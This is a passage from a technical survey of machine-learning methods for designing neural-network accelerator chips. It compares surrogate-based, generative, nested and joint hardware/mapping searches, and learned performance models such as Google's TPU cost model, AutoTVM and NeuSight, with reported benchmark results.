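Here f(x) is the predicted latency of a logged design and y is its simulated latency. The designs x⁻ are ones the current model predicts will be very fast, and an optimiser keeps searching for them during training. The designs x′ are the infeasible ones in the log. Because of the minus signs, training raises the predicted latency of both groups, by an amount that depends on α and β. The first term keeps a prediction low if the log supports it; otherwise the prediction rises and the design no longer looks fast. After training, the optimiser searches the finished model, and the simulator checks the 256 most promising designs.

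The table gives the simulated latency in milliseconds for five of the nine networks. Evolutionary search selected its own trials and could use up to as many feasible ones as PRIME's log contained.

| Network | Best chip in log | Ordinary surrogate | PRIME | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetEdgeTPU | 354 | 411 | 299 | 320 |
| M4 | 780 | 1,140 | 370 | 384 |
| M6 | 370 | 180 | 131 | 120 |
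| U-Net | 1,333 | 763 | 740 | 792 |
| Speech encoder | 585 | 150 | 131 | 865 |

On average, PRIME's chips ran 1.54 times as fast as those from evolutionary search. Most of this gain comes from the two speech networks, where the speedups were 5.8 and 6.6. On the other seven networks, PRIME's chips were about 4% faster on average, though slower on two. The ordinary surrogate also did well on the speech networks, so the large gap there comes mainly from evolutionary search getting stuck. Giving it four times as many simulations barely helped. Comparing PRIME with the ordinary surrogate is a better test of the penalties, and PRIME's chips were about 1.4 times as fast as the surrogate's across the nine networks.

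The speech networks have around 20 MB of weights each, several times as much as the others, and need more on-chip memory. In a search for one chip to run all nine networks, PRIME's design had half as many cores and twice as much memory per processing element as the design from evolutionary search. It was half the size and reduced average latency from 519 to 384 milliseconds, but U-Net, M5 and M6, which need more arithmetic, ran slower.

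Kumar and colleagues also compared PRIME's single-network designs with Google's Edge TPU, which engineers designed mainly for image networks. In simulation, PRIME's chips were 2.69 times as fast on average and a third smaller. The comparison favours PRIME because each of its chips had to run only one network.

PRIME used 93% less simulation time than evolutionary search for one network, and 99% less for seven networks together. PRIME's time covers only running the trained surrogate, not the simulations that produced the log, so the saving is real only if the log already exists or serves several searches. The log can serve several searches because one version of PRIME also takes a description of the network as input. For networks missing from its training data, the chips this version found were still about 1.25 times as fast as those from evolutionary search.

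### Generating a chip directly

Other researchers train a network to produce designs. Huang, Hong and colleagues present VAESA in *Learning A Continuous and Reconstructible Latent Space for Hardware Accelerator Design*. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a list of chip settings into a few continuous numbers and the other turns numbers like these back into settings. A search can then move smoothly through the compressed space, even by gradient descent, and decode its final point into chip settings.

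The compressed space helps only if fast chips lie near one another. When Kumar and colleagues trained a similar autoencoder on their own data, it didn't separate fast chips from slow ones.

Samajdar, Joseph and Krishna, in *AIRCHITECT*, trained a network to predict the best chip in one step instead of searching for it, and report 94.3% accuracy on test cases. The network treated every possible design as a separate label, so it had to grow with the design space. Seo, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *AIRCHITECT V2*, instead divide each setting's range into 16 intervals, and their network predicts both the interval and the position inside it. During training, the network also learns to predict performance and to give similar internal representations to workloads with similar best chips.

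The second version takes the three dimensions of a matrix multiplication and a dataflow, and returns a number of processing elements and a buffer size. It was trained on 100,000 workloads, each paired with the chip that ConfuciuX found for it. Seo and colleagues report that it was 15% better than earlier methods at finding the best designs, and that its chips cut latency by a factor of 1.7 on networks it hadn't seen. But the "best" designs are the ones ConfuciuX found, which may not be optimal. There are also only 64 × 12 = 768 possible answers, so a program could try them all in seconds with an analytical model that takes milliseconds per design. One-step prediction would be more useful for larger spaces or slower simulators.

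*DiffAxE* (2025) works in the opposite direction, starting from a performance target set by the user and generating chip settings that should achieve it. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps.

### Skipping unpromising simulations

A simulator's score shows that a chip is slow but not which part to change. CriticNPU addresses this for neural processing units (NPUs), another name for accelerators. A language model proposes chips, and a "mechanistic critic" selects which ones to simulate. The critic is a roofline model that learns from each simulation.

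The critic starts from the simulated time of every operation on an earlier chip. A compute-bound operation that took 2 milliseconds should take 1.33 milliseconds on a candidate with 1.5 times the arithmetic rate. A memory-bound operation should still take 2 milliseconds if the bandwidth is unchanged. The critic adds up these times and skips the candidate if the total is worse than the best latency so far. After each simulation, it corrects its estimate of the fraction of the peak rate that each type of operation reaches. For one Llama model, this fraction was 54% for feed-forward layers and 15% for attention. The critic also gives the language model a description of what limits the current chip and what effect a proposed change should have.

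The critic's predictions were rough, with an average error of 47% in one test, but it mainly has to rank chips. To check for missed designs, He and colleagues simulated 60 of the candidates the critic had skipped. None was more than 1% better than the best chip at that point.

In the test on six language models described in the previous section, CriticNPU had the best or joint-best latency in 74% of prefill cases and 87.5% of decode cases, using an average of 54 simulations. Greedy search, which keeps improving one design through small changes, did so in 79% of prefill cases and 98% of decode cases, using about 130 simulations. On average, the chips from CriticNPU, greedy search and Bayesian optimisation were all within about 1% of the best known latency.

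The saving also differed between prefill and decode. To come within 2% of the best prefill latency, CriticNPU needed a median of 14 simulations and Bayesian optimisation needed 22. For decode, both needed 8. CriticNPU was weakest on decode for DeepSeek-V3, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, a pattern that the roofline doesn't capture well. All of these results come from one analytical simulator.

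### The hyperparameter lottery

Every search algorithm has its own settings, called hyperparameters, such as population size or mutation rate. *ArchGym* (Krishnan, Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested how much these hyperparameters matter. It gives all algorithms the same interface, through which an algorithm sends a list of chip settings and the simulator returns measurements such as latency and power, along with a single score.

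Krishnan and colleagues connected five algorithms (random search, Bayesian optimisation, a genetic algorithm, reinforcement learning and ant colony optimisation, which favours settings that have appeared in good designs) to four simulators:

| Problem | Simulator | Possible designs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory controller | DRAMSys | 1.9 × 10⁷ |
| Neural-network accelerator | Timeloop | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Chip for augmented and virtual reality | FARSI | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
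| Mapping of a network layer | MAESTRO | 10²⁴ |

Krishnan and colleagues ran more than 21,600 experiments with different hyperparameters, about 1.5 billion simulations in all. The same algorithm could do well or badly depending on its hyperparameters. The gap between the upper and lower quartiles of its results reached 90% for the memory controller, 40% for the augmented-reality chip and 20% for the accelerator. Yet every algorithm had at least one configuration that matched the best result. They call this the hyperparameter lottery. In one test, all five algorithms found a memory controller that met a one-watt target, each with a different combination of settings.

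They also retested GAMMA, the genetic mapping program, which adds mapping-specific operations, such as reordering, to the usual genetic ones. After about 4,000 tuning experiments, a plain genetic algorithm found faster mappings than GAMMA for two image networks.

The algorithms' relative performance did depend on the number of simulations. With 10,000 or fewer, reinforcement learning did poorly, while random search did about as well as the other three. Reinforcement learning improved greatly at 100,000, though the simpler methods remained competitive. Random search did much worse in Apollo, probably because so few of its designs were feasible.

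These results weaken any claim that one algorithm is best in general. Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues ran every method with its default hyperparameters, so P3BO's lead over Vizier was shown only for those defaults, on one design space. Kao and colleagues tested the competing genetic algorithm with only one mutation rate, and it might not have failed under tight budgets with another. PRIME's average gain depends on two networks on which the competing method got stuck. A fair comparison would show the spread of results over many hyperparameter settings and count the simulations used for tuning.

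If each simulation took an hour, ArchGym's 1.5 billion simulations would need about 170,000 years of computing. Engineers with a slow simulator can't tune this way, so it matters a great deal to them whether a method works well untuned. Kumar and colleagues chose PRIME's α and β from logged data, without running any simulations. When He and colleagues varied three of CriticNPU's hyperparameters on one model, the final latencies didn't change.

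Faster estimates would make tuning practical. Krishnan and colleagues used their logs to train a model that predicts the memory controller's latency, power and energy about 2,000 times as fast as the simulator. Training on data from several search algorithms made the model's average error 42 times smaller than training on data from ant colony optimisation alone, because each algorithm had explored different designs.

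## Searching the chip, the mapping and the compiler together

A poor mapping can make a good chip look bad, as Gilbert and colleagues found, and a mapping that suits one chip may not suit another. In *HASCO*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2021) built two matrix-multiplication accelerators on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. One had 16 × 16 processing elements, and the other had 8 × 8 and half the on-chip memory. Two programs did the same amount of on-chip work but ordered their loops differently. The first reached peak speed on the larger accelerator and the second on the smaller one, so an engineer who chose one program before comparing the accelerators would have misjudged one of them.

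This kind of error can reverse a result. *Learned Hardware/Software Co-Design of Neural Accelerators* (Shi, Sakhuja and colleagues, 2020) searched for a chip to run DQN, a network that plays Atari games. With mappings from the paper's own search, the chip's energy-delay product (EDP) was 40% better than that of Eyeriss, the MIT chip. With the best mapping that Timeloop's search found, the same hardware's EDP was 52% worse than Eyeriss's, so a hardware search that relied on Timeloop's mappings would have rejected it.

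### Nested search and joint search

Most programs put one search inside another. The outer search proposes a chip, the inner search looks for a good mapping of every layer, and the best results become the chip's score. Shi and colleagues tried 50 chips with 250 mappings per layer, which multiplies to 12,500 evaluations for each layer of the network. A shorter inner search takes less computation but makes the scores noisy, because the same chip may get a good mapping in one run and a poor one in the next.

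Joint search changes the chip and the mappings in the same step. *DiGamma* (Kao and colleagues) does this with a genetic algorithm. *DOSA* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) searches only over mappings and calculates the smallest chip that can run them. If the mapping for one layer keeps 4,096 weights and 896 inputs in the main buffer at one byte each, that layer needs about 5 KB. The layer that needs the most space sets the buffer size for the whole network.

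This removes the outer loop, and no mapping can be too big for its chip. But the search has to adjust every layer's mapping at once, with about 20 variables per layer, because one layer's mapping can enlarge the chip for all the others. A typical DOSA run takes 1,490 steps from each of seven starting points, about 10,400 evaluations in total.

### How FAST searches

FAST, the Google system that Zhang and colleagues built, is a nested search that also covers the compiler. Each trial has four steps:

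1. Vizier proposes the chip's settings and restricts the mappings to a few proven schemes, such as weight-stationary and output-stationary.
2. The simulator pads layers whose dimensions don't divide evenly into the chip's, then calls Timeloop to map each convolution and matrix product.
3. A solver decides which data to keep on the chip between operations (fusion).
4. The simulator estimates the total time and power, and Vizier uses the result to choose the next chip.

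The chip template covers several existing accelerator families. Every processing element has a systolic array and a vector unit. Large arrays with shared buffers give a design like the TPU, while 1 × 1 arrays with private buffers give one like Eyeriss. The search also sets the buffer sizes, the number of memory channels, the batch size and the size of a global on-chip memory, up to 256 MB.

For fusion, the solver estimates each layer's time as follows:

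**layer time = max(time with all data on the chip, time with all data off the chip − time saved by each item kept on the chip)**

It minimises the sum over all layers without overfilling the global memory. Intermediate results take up space only until the next operation has used them. Weights kept in this memory use space permanently, but the chip doesn't have to read them again for every request.

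A FAST search runs 5,000 trials of 10 minutes to two hours each, which would take between five weeks and 14 months if run one after another. Zhang and colleagues compared three of Vizier's algorithms on one network. A population-based method called Linear Combination Swarm beat both random sampling and the default Bayesian method after about 2,000 trials.

### Why EfficientNet and BERT ran poorly

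Zhang and colleagues first measured where existing hardware lost time. EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers, relies on depthwise convolutions, which save arithmetic by applying each filter to only one channel of the data. On the TPU v3's 128 × 128 arrays, a 3 × 3 depthwise filter can use at most 9/128 of the multipliers. In EfficientNet-B7, the largest of the family, depthwise convolutions account for 5% of the arithmetic but 65% of the running time, and the network reaches only 14.8% of the chip's peak throughput. Memory bandwidth is a second bottleneck. Without fusion, the EfficientNets perform 13 to 35 operations per byte of memory traffic, and the TPU v3 needs 137 to reach its peak.

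BERT, a language model, spends much of its time on large matrix products that run at 65% to 75% of the chip's peak. Its attention layers are less efficient. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, runs on the vector unit at less than 1% of peak. In BERT's self-attention, as in GPT-3's, the inputs in a batch share no matrix that the chip could load once and reuse. The time these two steps take grows with the square of the text's length and makes up most of the running time for long texts.

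For EfficientNet-B7, FAST found two very different chips with the same Perf/TDP, or performance per rated watt:

| | TPU v3 (modelled) | FAST-Large | FAST-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic arrays | 4 of 128 × 128 | 64 of 32 × 32 | 8 of 64 × 32 |
| Peak operations per second | 123 trillion | 131 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 448 GB/s | 448 GB/s |
| Global on-chip memory | 32 MB | 128 MB | 8 MB |
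| Share of peak reached | 14% | 61% | 74% |
| Latency | 609 ms | 11 ms | 265 ms |
| Relative Perf/TDP | 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

FAST-Large uses its big memory for fusion, which raises the operations per byte from 63 to 383 and cuts the share of time spent waiting for off-chip memory from 63% to 9%. FAST-Small doesn't use fusion, and it has so few multipliers that its bandwidth is nearly sufficient. Only FAST-Large meets the 15-millisecond limit for image classification in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, so an operator who needs quick answers can't choose by Perf/TDP alone.

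Zhang and colleagues also restored the TPU v3's features in FAST-Large one at a time. On BERT with 1,024 tokens, FAST-Large had 2.39 times the baseline's Perf/TDP. This fell to 1.35 with 128 × 128 arrays, 1.22 with a 16 MB global memory and 1.05 without fusion. The larger memory brought no speedup when fusion was off. A search over chips alone would therefore have found no benefit in adding that memory, and a compiler search on the old chip would have had little room for fusion.

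### A simulated chip against a simulated TPU

Across 13 workloads, chips that were each tuned to a single workload averaged 3.7 times the Perf/TDP of the TPU v3. The average was 6.4 times for the EfficientNets and 2.7 times for BERT. A single chip tuned for five workloads together averaged 2.4 times.

Google built none of these designs, and the TPU v3 in the comparison is also simulated. Zhang and colleagues modelled it as if it were made with the same sub-10-nanometre process as the new designs, so the gains don't come from smaller transistors. Their simulator's estimates for the real TPU v3 were within about 8% of measured speeds on average, and tended to be slightly optimistic. Simulating the baseline as well should cancel some of that optimism. But they could check the simulator only against an existing chip, and it may be less accurate for a design with 64 small arrays around a 128 MB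 memory. FAST's designs also only run trained networks, while the TPU v3 can train them too, across thousands of chips.

### When a custom chip pays for itself

Zhang and colleagues estimate the return on investment (ROI) from the money an operator saves by replacing its current accelerators:

**ROI = cost of current accelerators × (1 − 1/S) / cost of developing the new chip**

The first cost covers buying the accelerators and running them for three years. The development cost includes engineering, masks for manufacturing, and licences. The 65 engineer-years come to about $26 million, at $396,000 a year including overheads. S is the improvement in performance per total cost, but the paper uses Perf/TDP as a substitute for that measure. An ROI of 1 means breaking even.

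The saving levels off quickly as S rises. A chip with S = 1.5 saves a third of the old cost and one with S = 100 saves 99%, so replacing 8,000 accelerators with the S = 1.5 chip saves more than replacing 2,000 with the S = 100 chip. The single-workload chips break even at 2,164 to 3,534 units, and the shared chip breaks even at 2,792.

These volumes may be too low. Google's costs are secret, so the calculation uses the list price of an Nvidia server, $199,000 for eight A100 GPUs. If a TPU costs Google less than that, replacing it saves less. The calculation also assumes that the operator will still be running the same workload when the chip arrives and for three years afterwards. On the other hand, it leaves out revenue from faster answers and growth in demand.

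### Gains that depend on the baseline

Reported gains from other joint searches range from 16% to more than a hundredfold. In *Leveraging Domain Information for the Efficient Automated Design of Deep Learning Accelerators*, Sakhuja, Shi and Lin present Spotlight, a nested Bayesian search that tries 100 chips with 100 mappings per layer. Its statistical model uses quantities that experts know to be important, such as the share of processing elements in use, because raw settings such as loop order have no natural scale. HASCO also chooses the hardware's basic operation, such as a dot product, a matrix product or a convolution. It uses Bayesian optimisation for the chip, and reinforcement learning with simple heuristics for the software.

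| Search | Estimator | Compared with | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Timeloop | Eyeriss | EDP 16–40% better |
| HASCO | FPGA prototypes | Hardware and software developed separately | Latency 1.25–1.44× lower |
| Spotlight | MAESTRO | Model of an Eyeriss-like chip | EDP 44× lower (ResNet-50) |
| DOSA | Timeloop | Random search | EDP 2.8× lower |

The first and third rows come from overlapping teams at the University of Texas, and both use Eyeriss as a baseline. For ResNet, the earlier search, by Shi and colleagues, improved EDP by 18%, while Spotlight improved it by a factor of 44. Shi and colleagues gave their chips the same computing and storage resources as Eyeriss, whereas Spotlight could divide a fixed area freely. MAESTRO can also only approximate Eyeriss, so the factor of 44 is weak evidence of how Spotlight's designs compare with the real chip.

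Spotlight's chip for ResNet-50 also ran 135 times as fast as one from ConfuciuX, the reinforcement-learning program, but even the Eyeriss-like chip ran about 11 times as fast as ConfuciuX's. Sakhuja and colleagues ran ConfuciuX with its default configuration, and ConfuciuX can't choose tile sizes to match the buffers.

HASCO's gains are smaller but better supported, because Xiao and colleagues ran the designs on FPGAs and used automatically tuned software for the baseline. The average gain over the accelerator's hand-written library was 2.14×. The hardware search accounted for about 30% of the latency reduction over the tuned baseline, and the software search accounted for the rest.

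### DOSA and its test on RTL

DOSA uses gradient descent without a trained surrogate. Hong and colleagues rewrote Timeloop's calculation as differentiable formulas, which give the slope of EDP directly. On 10,000 mappings, the formulas' EDP was within 0.18% of Timeloop's on average. The search adjusts all the tile sizes to lower EDP. Every few hundred steps, it rounds them to values that divide the layers evenly and picks the best of three loop orders for each memory level.

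After about 10,000 evaluations, DOSA's designs had an energy-delay product (EDP) 2.8 times lower than random search's and 12.6 times lower than a nested Bayesian search's. With fewer than about 1,000 evaluations, the Bayesian search was ahead. DOSA lowered EDP by a factor of 5.75 from the random chips it started with. When CoSA supplied the mappings for both the starting and final chips, the new hardware lowered EDP by a factor of 3.21. Replacing CoSA's mappings with DOSA's own lowered it by a further factor of 1.79.

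Hong and colleagues then tested DOSA on Gemmini, an open-source accelerator, by simulating its RTL cycle by cycle in FireSim. They fixed the array at 16 × 16 and searched only for buffer sizes and mappings. With the formulas alone, DOSA's designs had 1.48 times lower EDP than Gemmini's hand-tuned default. When they added a small neural network, trained on 1,567 RTL measurements to correct the predicted latency, EDP was 1.82 times lower than the default.

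The gain holds with realistic latency figures from RTL, but the energy figures still came from a model. DOSA also made both buffers about twice the default size or larger, and EDP does not directly account for the extra area.

*Polaris* (Sakhuja, Hong and Lin, 2024) ran RTL simulations during the search instead of saving them for the final designs. It is a nested search that tries eight chips with six mappings per layer. In 3.3 hours it found designs with 2.7 times lower EDP than DOSA's best, helped by a model already trained on RTL results. Part of the gain came from 32 × 32 arrays, which DOSA's test had excluded. When both programs were limited to changing the mappings on DOSA's hardware, Polaris still led, but by less. A joint search therefore isn't always better than a nested one, especially if the nested search has more accurate estimates and more freedom in choosing the chip.

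### The price of generality

In FAST's results, the chip shared across five workloads averages 2.4 on performance per watt, about 14% less than the 2.8 that single-workload chips average on the same five. Comparing 2.4 with the single-workload chips' overall average of 3.7 overstates the loss, at about a third, because the 3.7 covers 13 workloads. Eight of those are EfficientNets, which had the most to gain, and only one of the eight is among the shared chip's five.

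The loss is probably small because the same changes, smaller arrays and a larger global memory, help all five. FAST-Large, tuned only for EfficientNet-B7, reached 2.95 times the baseline on ResNet-50, while the chip tuned for ResNet-50 reached 2.65. These two figures come from slightly different calculations, one of which gives FAST-Large a score of 4.27 on B7 and the other 3.9. Even allowing for that difference, tuning the chip to ResNet-50 brought no clear benefit.

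Spotlight reports a larger gap between shared and specialised chips. A chip designed for four image networks and a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, had about twice the EDP of the specialised chips on all four image networks and 29 times on the Transformer. Yet a chip designed for only three image networks had just 12 times the specialised chip's EDP on the Transformer, which wasn't included in the search. Sakhuja and colleagues suspect that their program couldn't learn from hundreds of different layers at once. If so, much of the factor of 29 comes from a poor search.

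In FAST, the shared chip has a lower break-even volume than separate chips for the five workloads, even though it is less efficient. It would need 2,792 units to recover its development costs, compared with about 12,700 in total for the separate chips.

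## Learned models that predict speed in place of simulators

The small network that corrected DOSA's latency estimates is a learned performance model, which uses past measurements or simulations to predict how a new program or chip will perform. Much of the evidence about these models comes from compilers, where engineers can check the predictions on real chips.

### Inputs, outputs and losses

The model takes as input a program and the compiler settings under test, such as tile sizes, plus a description of the chip if the search also changes the chip. It usually predicts running time, but it can also predict energy or area if its training data include them. *An Evaluation of Edge TPU Accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network, trained on data from a cycle-accurate simulator, that estimates several performance metrics of Google's small accelerators.

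Training minimises a loss, often the squared difference between predicted and measured times. But a compiler that has to pick one tile size only needs to know which is fastest. In this made-up example, two models predict the running time of a kernel, in microseconds:

| Tile size | Measured | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 150 | 108 |
| Medium | 110 | 165 | 104 |
| Large | 150 | 225 | 150 |

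Model A's predictions are all 50% too high, but it still ranks the fastest tile size first. Model B's average error is under 5%, but the tile size it ranks first is 10% slower than the best. Researchers measure ranking with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Model A scores 1 and model B scores 0.33.

A ranking loss trains for order directly. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs*, use this one:

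**loss = sum over pairs of log(1 + e^(−d))**

Here d is the predicted cost of the slower program minus that of the faster one. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if d is 2, and 2.13 if the model has the order backwards and d is −2. Adding the same amount to every prediction does not change the loss.

The benefit of training with a ranking loss instead of squared error varies. Chen and colleagues found the ranking loss equal to or slightly better than squared error. *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (Kaufman, Phothilimthana and colleagues, 2020) reports that a model trained with a ranking loss chose tile sizes that were on average 6.8% slower than the best, compared with 17.7% for a model trained with squared error.

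### Google's model for TPUs

Kaufman and colleagues built their model for XLA, Google's neural-network compiler. It predicts a kernel's running time as follows:

1. It represents the kernel as a graph. Each node is an operation, with its type, output shape, memory layout and the proposed tile size, and arrows show where the data go.
2. A graph neural network updates each node's description three times, using those of its neighbours. This is how information about an operation's inputs reaches its node.
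3. A second network combines the nodes into one description of the kernel, and a final layer turns this into a prediction.

TPUs run one kernel at a time, so the compiler can estimate a whole program's time by adding up its kernels' times. It compares these totals when deciding which operations to fuse, so the model has to predict actual times. For that task, the team trained the model with squared error on the logarithm of the time, because kernels take anywhere from a nanosecond to a second.

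The 104 programs in the dataset yielded 25 million measurements for tile sizes and 208 million for fusion. The baseline was XLA's hand-tuned analytical model, which estimates data transfer time and computation time and takes the longer. The team tested both models on randomly chosen programs, and again on programs picked to be unlike the training data.

| Task and measure | Test programs | Learned | Analytical |
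|---|---|---|---|
| Tile size: slowdown from the best choice | Random | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Tile size: slowdown from the best choice | Dissimilar | 6.4% | 2.3% |
| Fusion: error in predicted time | Random | 4.5% | 31.1% |
| Fusion: error in predicted time | Dissimilar | 6.2% | 18.1% |

The fusion comparison favors the learned model, because engineers had designed the analytical model only to compare tile sizes within a kernel. On that task, the learned model did worse on unfamiliar programs. For one of them, the tile sizes it selected were 16.9% slower than the best, compared with 1.2% for the analytical model.

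The learned model was most useful for reducing time on the TPU. XLA's autotuner, a program that searches for good compiler settings, normally tests fusion choices on a TPU. When it used the model's predictions on a CPU for an hour and then tested on a TPU for one minute, it found programs as fast as those it found in ten minutes using only the TPU. For tile sizes, the autotuner used the learned model to select ten candidates per kernel, then tested them on the TPU to choose one. The results were within 1–3% of those from the analytical model's ten candidates.

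Google also uses this method in production. *TpuGraphs* (Phothilimthana, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tile-size autotuner runs daily on the company's most heavily used kernels and saves about 2% of all TPU computing time. The learned model chooses which tile sizes to test, which makes the autotuner's search about 20 times shorter.

### TpuGraphs and its competition

TpuGraphs is a public dataset of running times on the TPU v3. It has 13 million measurements of single kernels with different tile sizes and 31 million of whole programs with different memory layouts. The programs average 7,700 operations. A layout is the order in which memory stores an array, such as row by row or column by column. If one operation produces a layout that the next can't use, the compiler must insert a copy, so choosing the fastest layout for each operation may not give the fastest program.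 *Advancements in machine learning for machine learning* (Phothilimthana and Perozzi, 2023) reports speedups of up to 32% from choosing the best layout instead of the compiler's default.

The main task is to rank layouts for programs that aren't in the training data. For each test program, Phothilimthana and colleagues gave their baseline model 1,000 layouts. Its first choice was on average 4% to 14% slower than the best layout, depending on the set of programs. Measuring its top ten on hardware and keeping the fastest reduced the slowdown to between 0.6% and 5.7%.

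Google then held a public competition on the dataset, which drew 792 participants in 616 teams. Many teams shrank the graphs by keeping only the operations with adjustable layouts and their neighbours. One winning team added a layer that compares candidate layouts with one another inside the network, instead of scoring each separately. Khizbullin, Rocha de Andrade and colleagues (2024) describe a model with such a layer in *Graph neural networks with configuration cross-attention for tensor compilers*. The table compares Kendall's tau for this model and the baseline on validation data.

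| Programs | Layouts | Baseline | Khizbullin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Random | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Mixed | Near the default | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Transformers | Random | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Transformers | Near the default | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The comparison layer accounts for only 0.02 to 0.03 of these scores. Removing the connections between operations lowered them by 0.12 to 0.23.

The new model ranks random layouts of Transformers almost perfectly but does much worse on layouts near the default. Google collected the near-default layouts with a genetic search, so their running times are close together, like those of the candidates an autotuner compares late in a search.

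### Models that learn during the search

Google's model learns from data collected in advance. AutoTVM, the system that Chen and colleagues built, starts with no data and trains its model as it searches for a fast version of one operation:

1. Simulated annealing looks for versions with good predicted times.
2. The program selects a varied batch of these and adds a few random ones, about 5% of the batch.
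3. It compiles the batch and runs it on the chip, which takes a few seconds per version.
4. It retrains the model on the new results and repeats.

On an Nvidia GPU, AutoTVM found code that ran twice as fast as the code found by random search. Reusing data from earlier operations made the search 2 to 10 times as fast.

*Ansor* (2020) follows a similar loop with an evolutionary search, but trains its model with a different loss:

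**loss = y × (prediction − y)²**

Here y is the program's measured speed as a fraction of the fastest version's. If the model predicts a speed of 0.8 instead of 1 for the fastest program, the loss is 0.04. The same error of 0.2 on a program with a speed of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.004. Errors on slow programs matter less because the search will discard those programs. Ansor usually measures fewer than 30,000 programs per neural network, so it can train a new model from scratch every round.

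More recent work tries to avoid training a new model from scratch for each chip. *TCL* (2026) combines training on large existing datasets with transfer learning, which adapts a model to new hardware. *COGNATE* (2025) keeps the parts of the model that describe the program and its settings the same across chips, so a new chip needs little data. *Learned Cost Model for Placement on Reconfigurable Dataflow Hardware* (2025) reports that a learned model cut latency by about 9% compared with hand-written rules. Compilers also change over a chip's life. After major changes, the paper's retrained model still gave over 5% more throughput on BERT-large, but only about 1% more on GPT-2 XL.

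### Predicting unfamiliar chips

A model used to choose between chips has to predict the speed of hardware that nobody has measured. Larger networks don't solve this problem. In *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference* (2024), Lee, Phanishayee and Mahajan trained networks to predict how long matrix multiplications take, using dimensions up to 1,024, and tested them on larger ones too. Increasing the networks from 8 layers to 16 reduced the error on sizes within the training range from 28% to 22%, but raised it on the larger ones from 71% to 81%.

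Their own system, NeuSight, predicts only what simple formulas can't calculate. A GPU divides a matrix product into tiles and runs them in waves across its processor cores. If the output is 4,096 × 4,096 and the tiles are 128 × 256, there are 512 tiles. An H100 GPU has 132 cores, so it needs four waves. NeuSight uses the roofline formula to calculate the highest possible speed for a tile, then multiplies it by the predicted utilisation:

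**utilisation = α − β / number of waves**

A small network computes α and β from the properties of the GPU and the tile. Both are between 0 and 1, and no prediction can exceed the roofline. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.4, for example, utilisation is 50% with one wave and 80% with four.

The team trained NeuSight on five Nvidia GPUs and tested it on three others, including the newer H100. Its average error on these three was 8.1%. Habitat, an earlier network that predicts some kernels' times directly, had an average error of 724% with the same training data. The roofline formula alone was off by 31% on inference across all the GPUs tested, so it accounts for much of NeuSight's robustness. All these GPUs share the same basic structure, so an accelerator with a very different layout would be a harder test.

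*Concorde* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to general-purpose processors. For each component, such as a load queue, a simple model calculates how fast the program could run if everything else were unlimited. Using the lowest of these limits as the predicted speed gives an average error of 65%. Most of this error comes from branch mispredictions (the processor's wrong guesses about which instructions come next), which the limits leave out. In cases without mispredictions, the error is 11%. A small network, trained on about 790,000 simulations, learns the effects of mispredictions and of interactions between bottlenecks, and reduces the overall error to 2%. Concorde covers 2.2 × 10²³ possible processors and is more than 100,000 times as fast as the simulator. However, preparing one stretch of a program takes as long as 7 to 107 simulations, so Concorde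 saves time only if engineers test many designs.

Concorde's error was higher on a real design, the Arm N1 (3.25%), than on random processors. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues suggest this is because random processors often have one dominant bottleneck, while engineers balance real ones. A good search also tends to produce balanced designs, so the error on random processors probably understates the error on the designs it selects.

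NeuSight and Concorde both depend on engineers to choose the right inputs. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) avoids this by giving a language model the system's logs as text and training it to write the result as a number, one token at a time. The probabilities the model assigns to different numbers also indicate how uncertain the prediction is. The tests used Google's Borg computing clusters, so they don't show how well the method would work for chip designs.

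### Why search finds the worst errors

As in the PRIME tests, a search for the lowest predicted running time tends to find designs whose time the model badly underestimates. Suppose 1,000 designs all take 100 milliseconds, and a model's predictions vary randomly around that with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. The average error is only 4%, but the lowest prediction will be about 84 milliseconds, so the search would usually choose that design over one that really takes 90. With a million designs, the lowest prediction would be about 76 milliseconds. The problem is often worse for learned models, because a search moves toward unusual designs that are scarce in the training data.

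In *Tensor Seeks Layout*, Eisenhofer, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Trainium, Amazon's accelerator. Their performance model was analytical rather than learned, but a search exploits errors in either kind. They compared Amazon's hand-written layout rules with a solver designed to find the layout the model predicted would be fastest. The model estimated that the rules' layouts were only about 3% worse than the solver's on average. On the chip, however, the solver's layout for ResNet-50 took 63.9 million clock cycles, compared with 20.9 million for the rules' layout. The model mainly underestimated data transfers that later compiler steps add. This threefold slowdown occurred even though the model ranked 87% of pairs correctly.

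The solver did better on ordinary Transformers, matching or beating every other method on 8 of 12 networks. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that a better search helps only when the current search falls short of the optimum by more than the model's error.

One remedy is to collect new data on the candidates the search is exploring. AutoTVM and Ansor do this every round, so the next model is trained on any programs that turned out slower than predicted. When new simulations aren't available, PRIME's penalty serves a similar purpose by raising the predictions for designs that the data don't support.

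There is less evidence that uncertainty estimates improve the search. Chen and colleagues trained five models on different samples of their data and used the variation between the models' predictions to guide AutoTVM, but the search didn't improve. They suggest that AutoTVM may already have had enough data. Like Bayesian optimisation, their method used uncertainty to explore, so the result is little evidence about whether it helps to avoid candidates whose predicted speeds are uncertain.

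Hybrid models such as NeuSight limit how wrong a prediction can be. Engineers can also correct an analytical model one part at a time. For Trainium, Eisenhofer and colleagues propose fitting only the data-transfer times to a small set of measurements, which would improve every search that uses the model.

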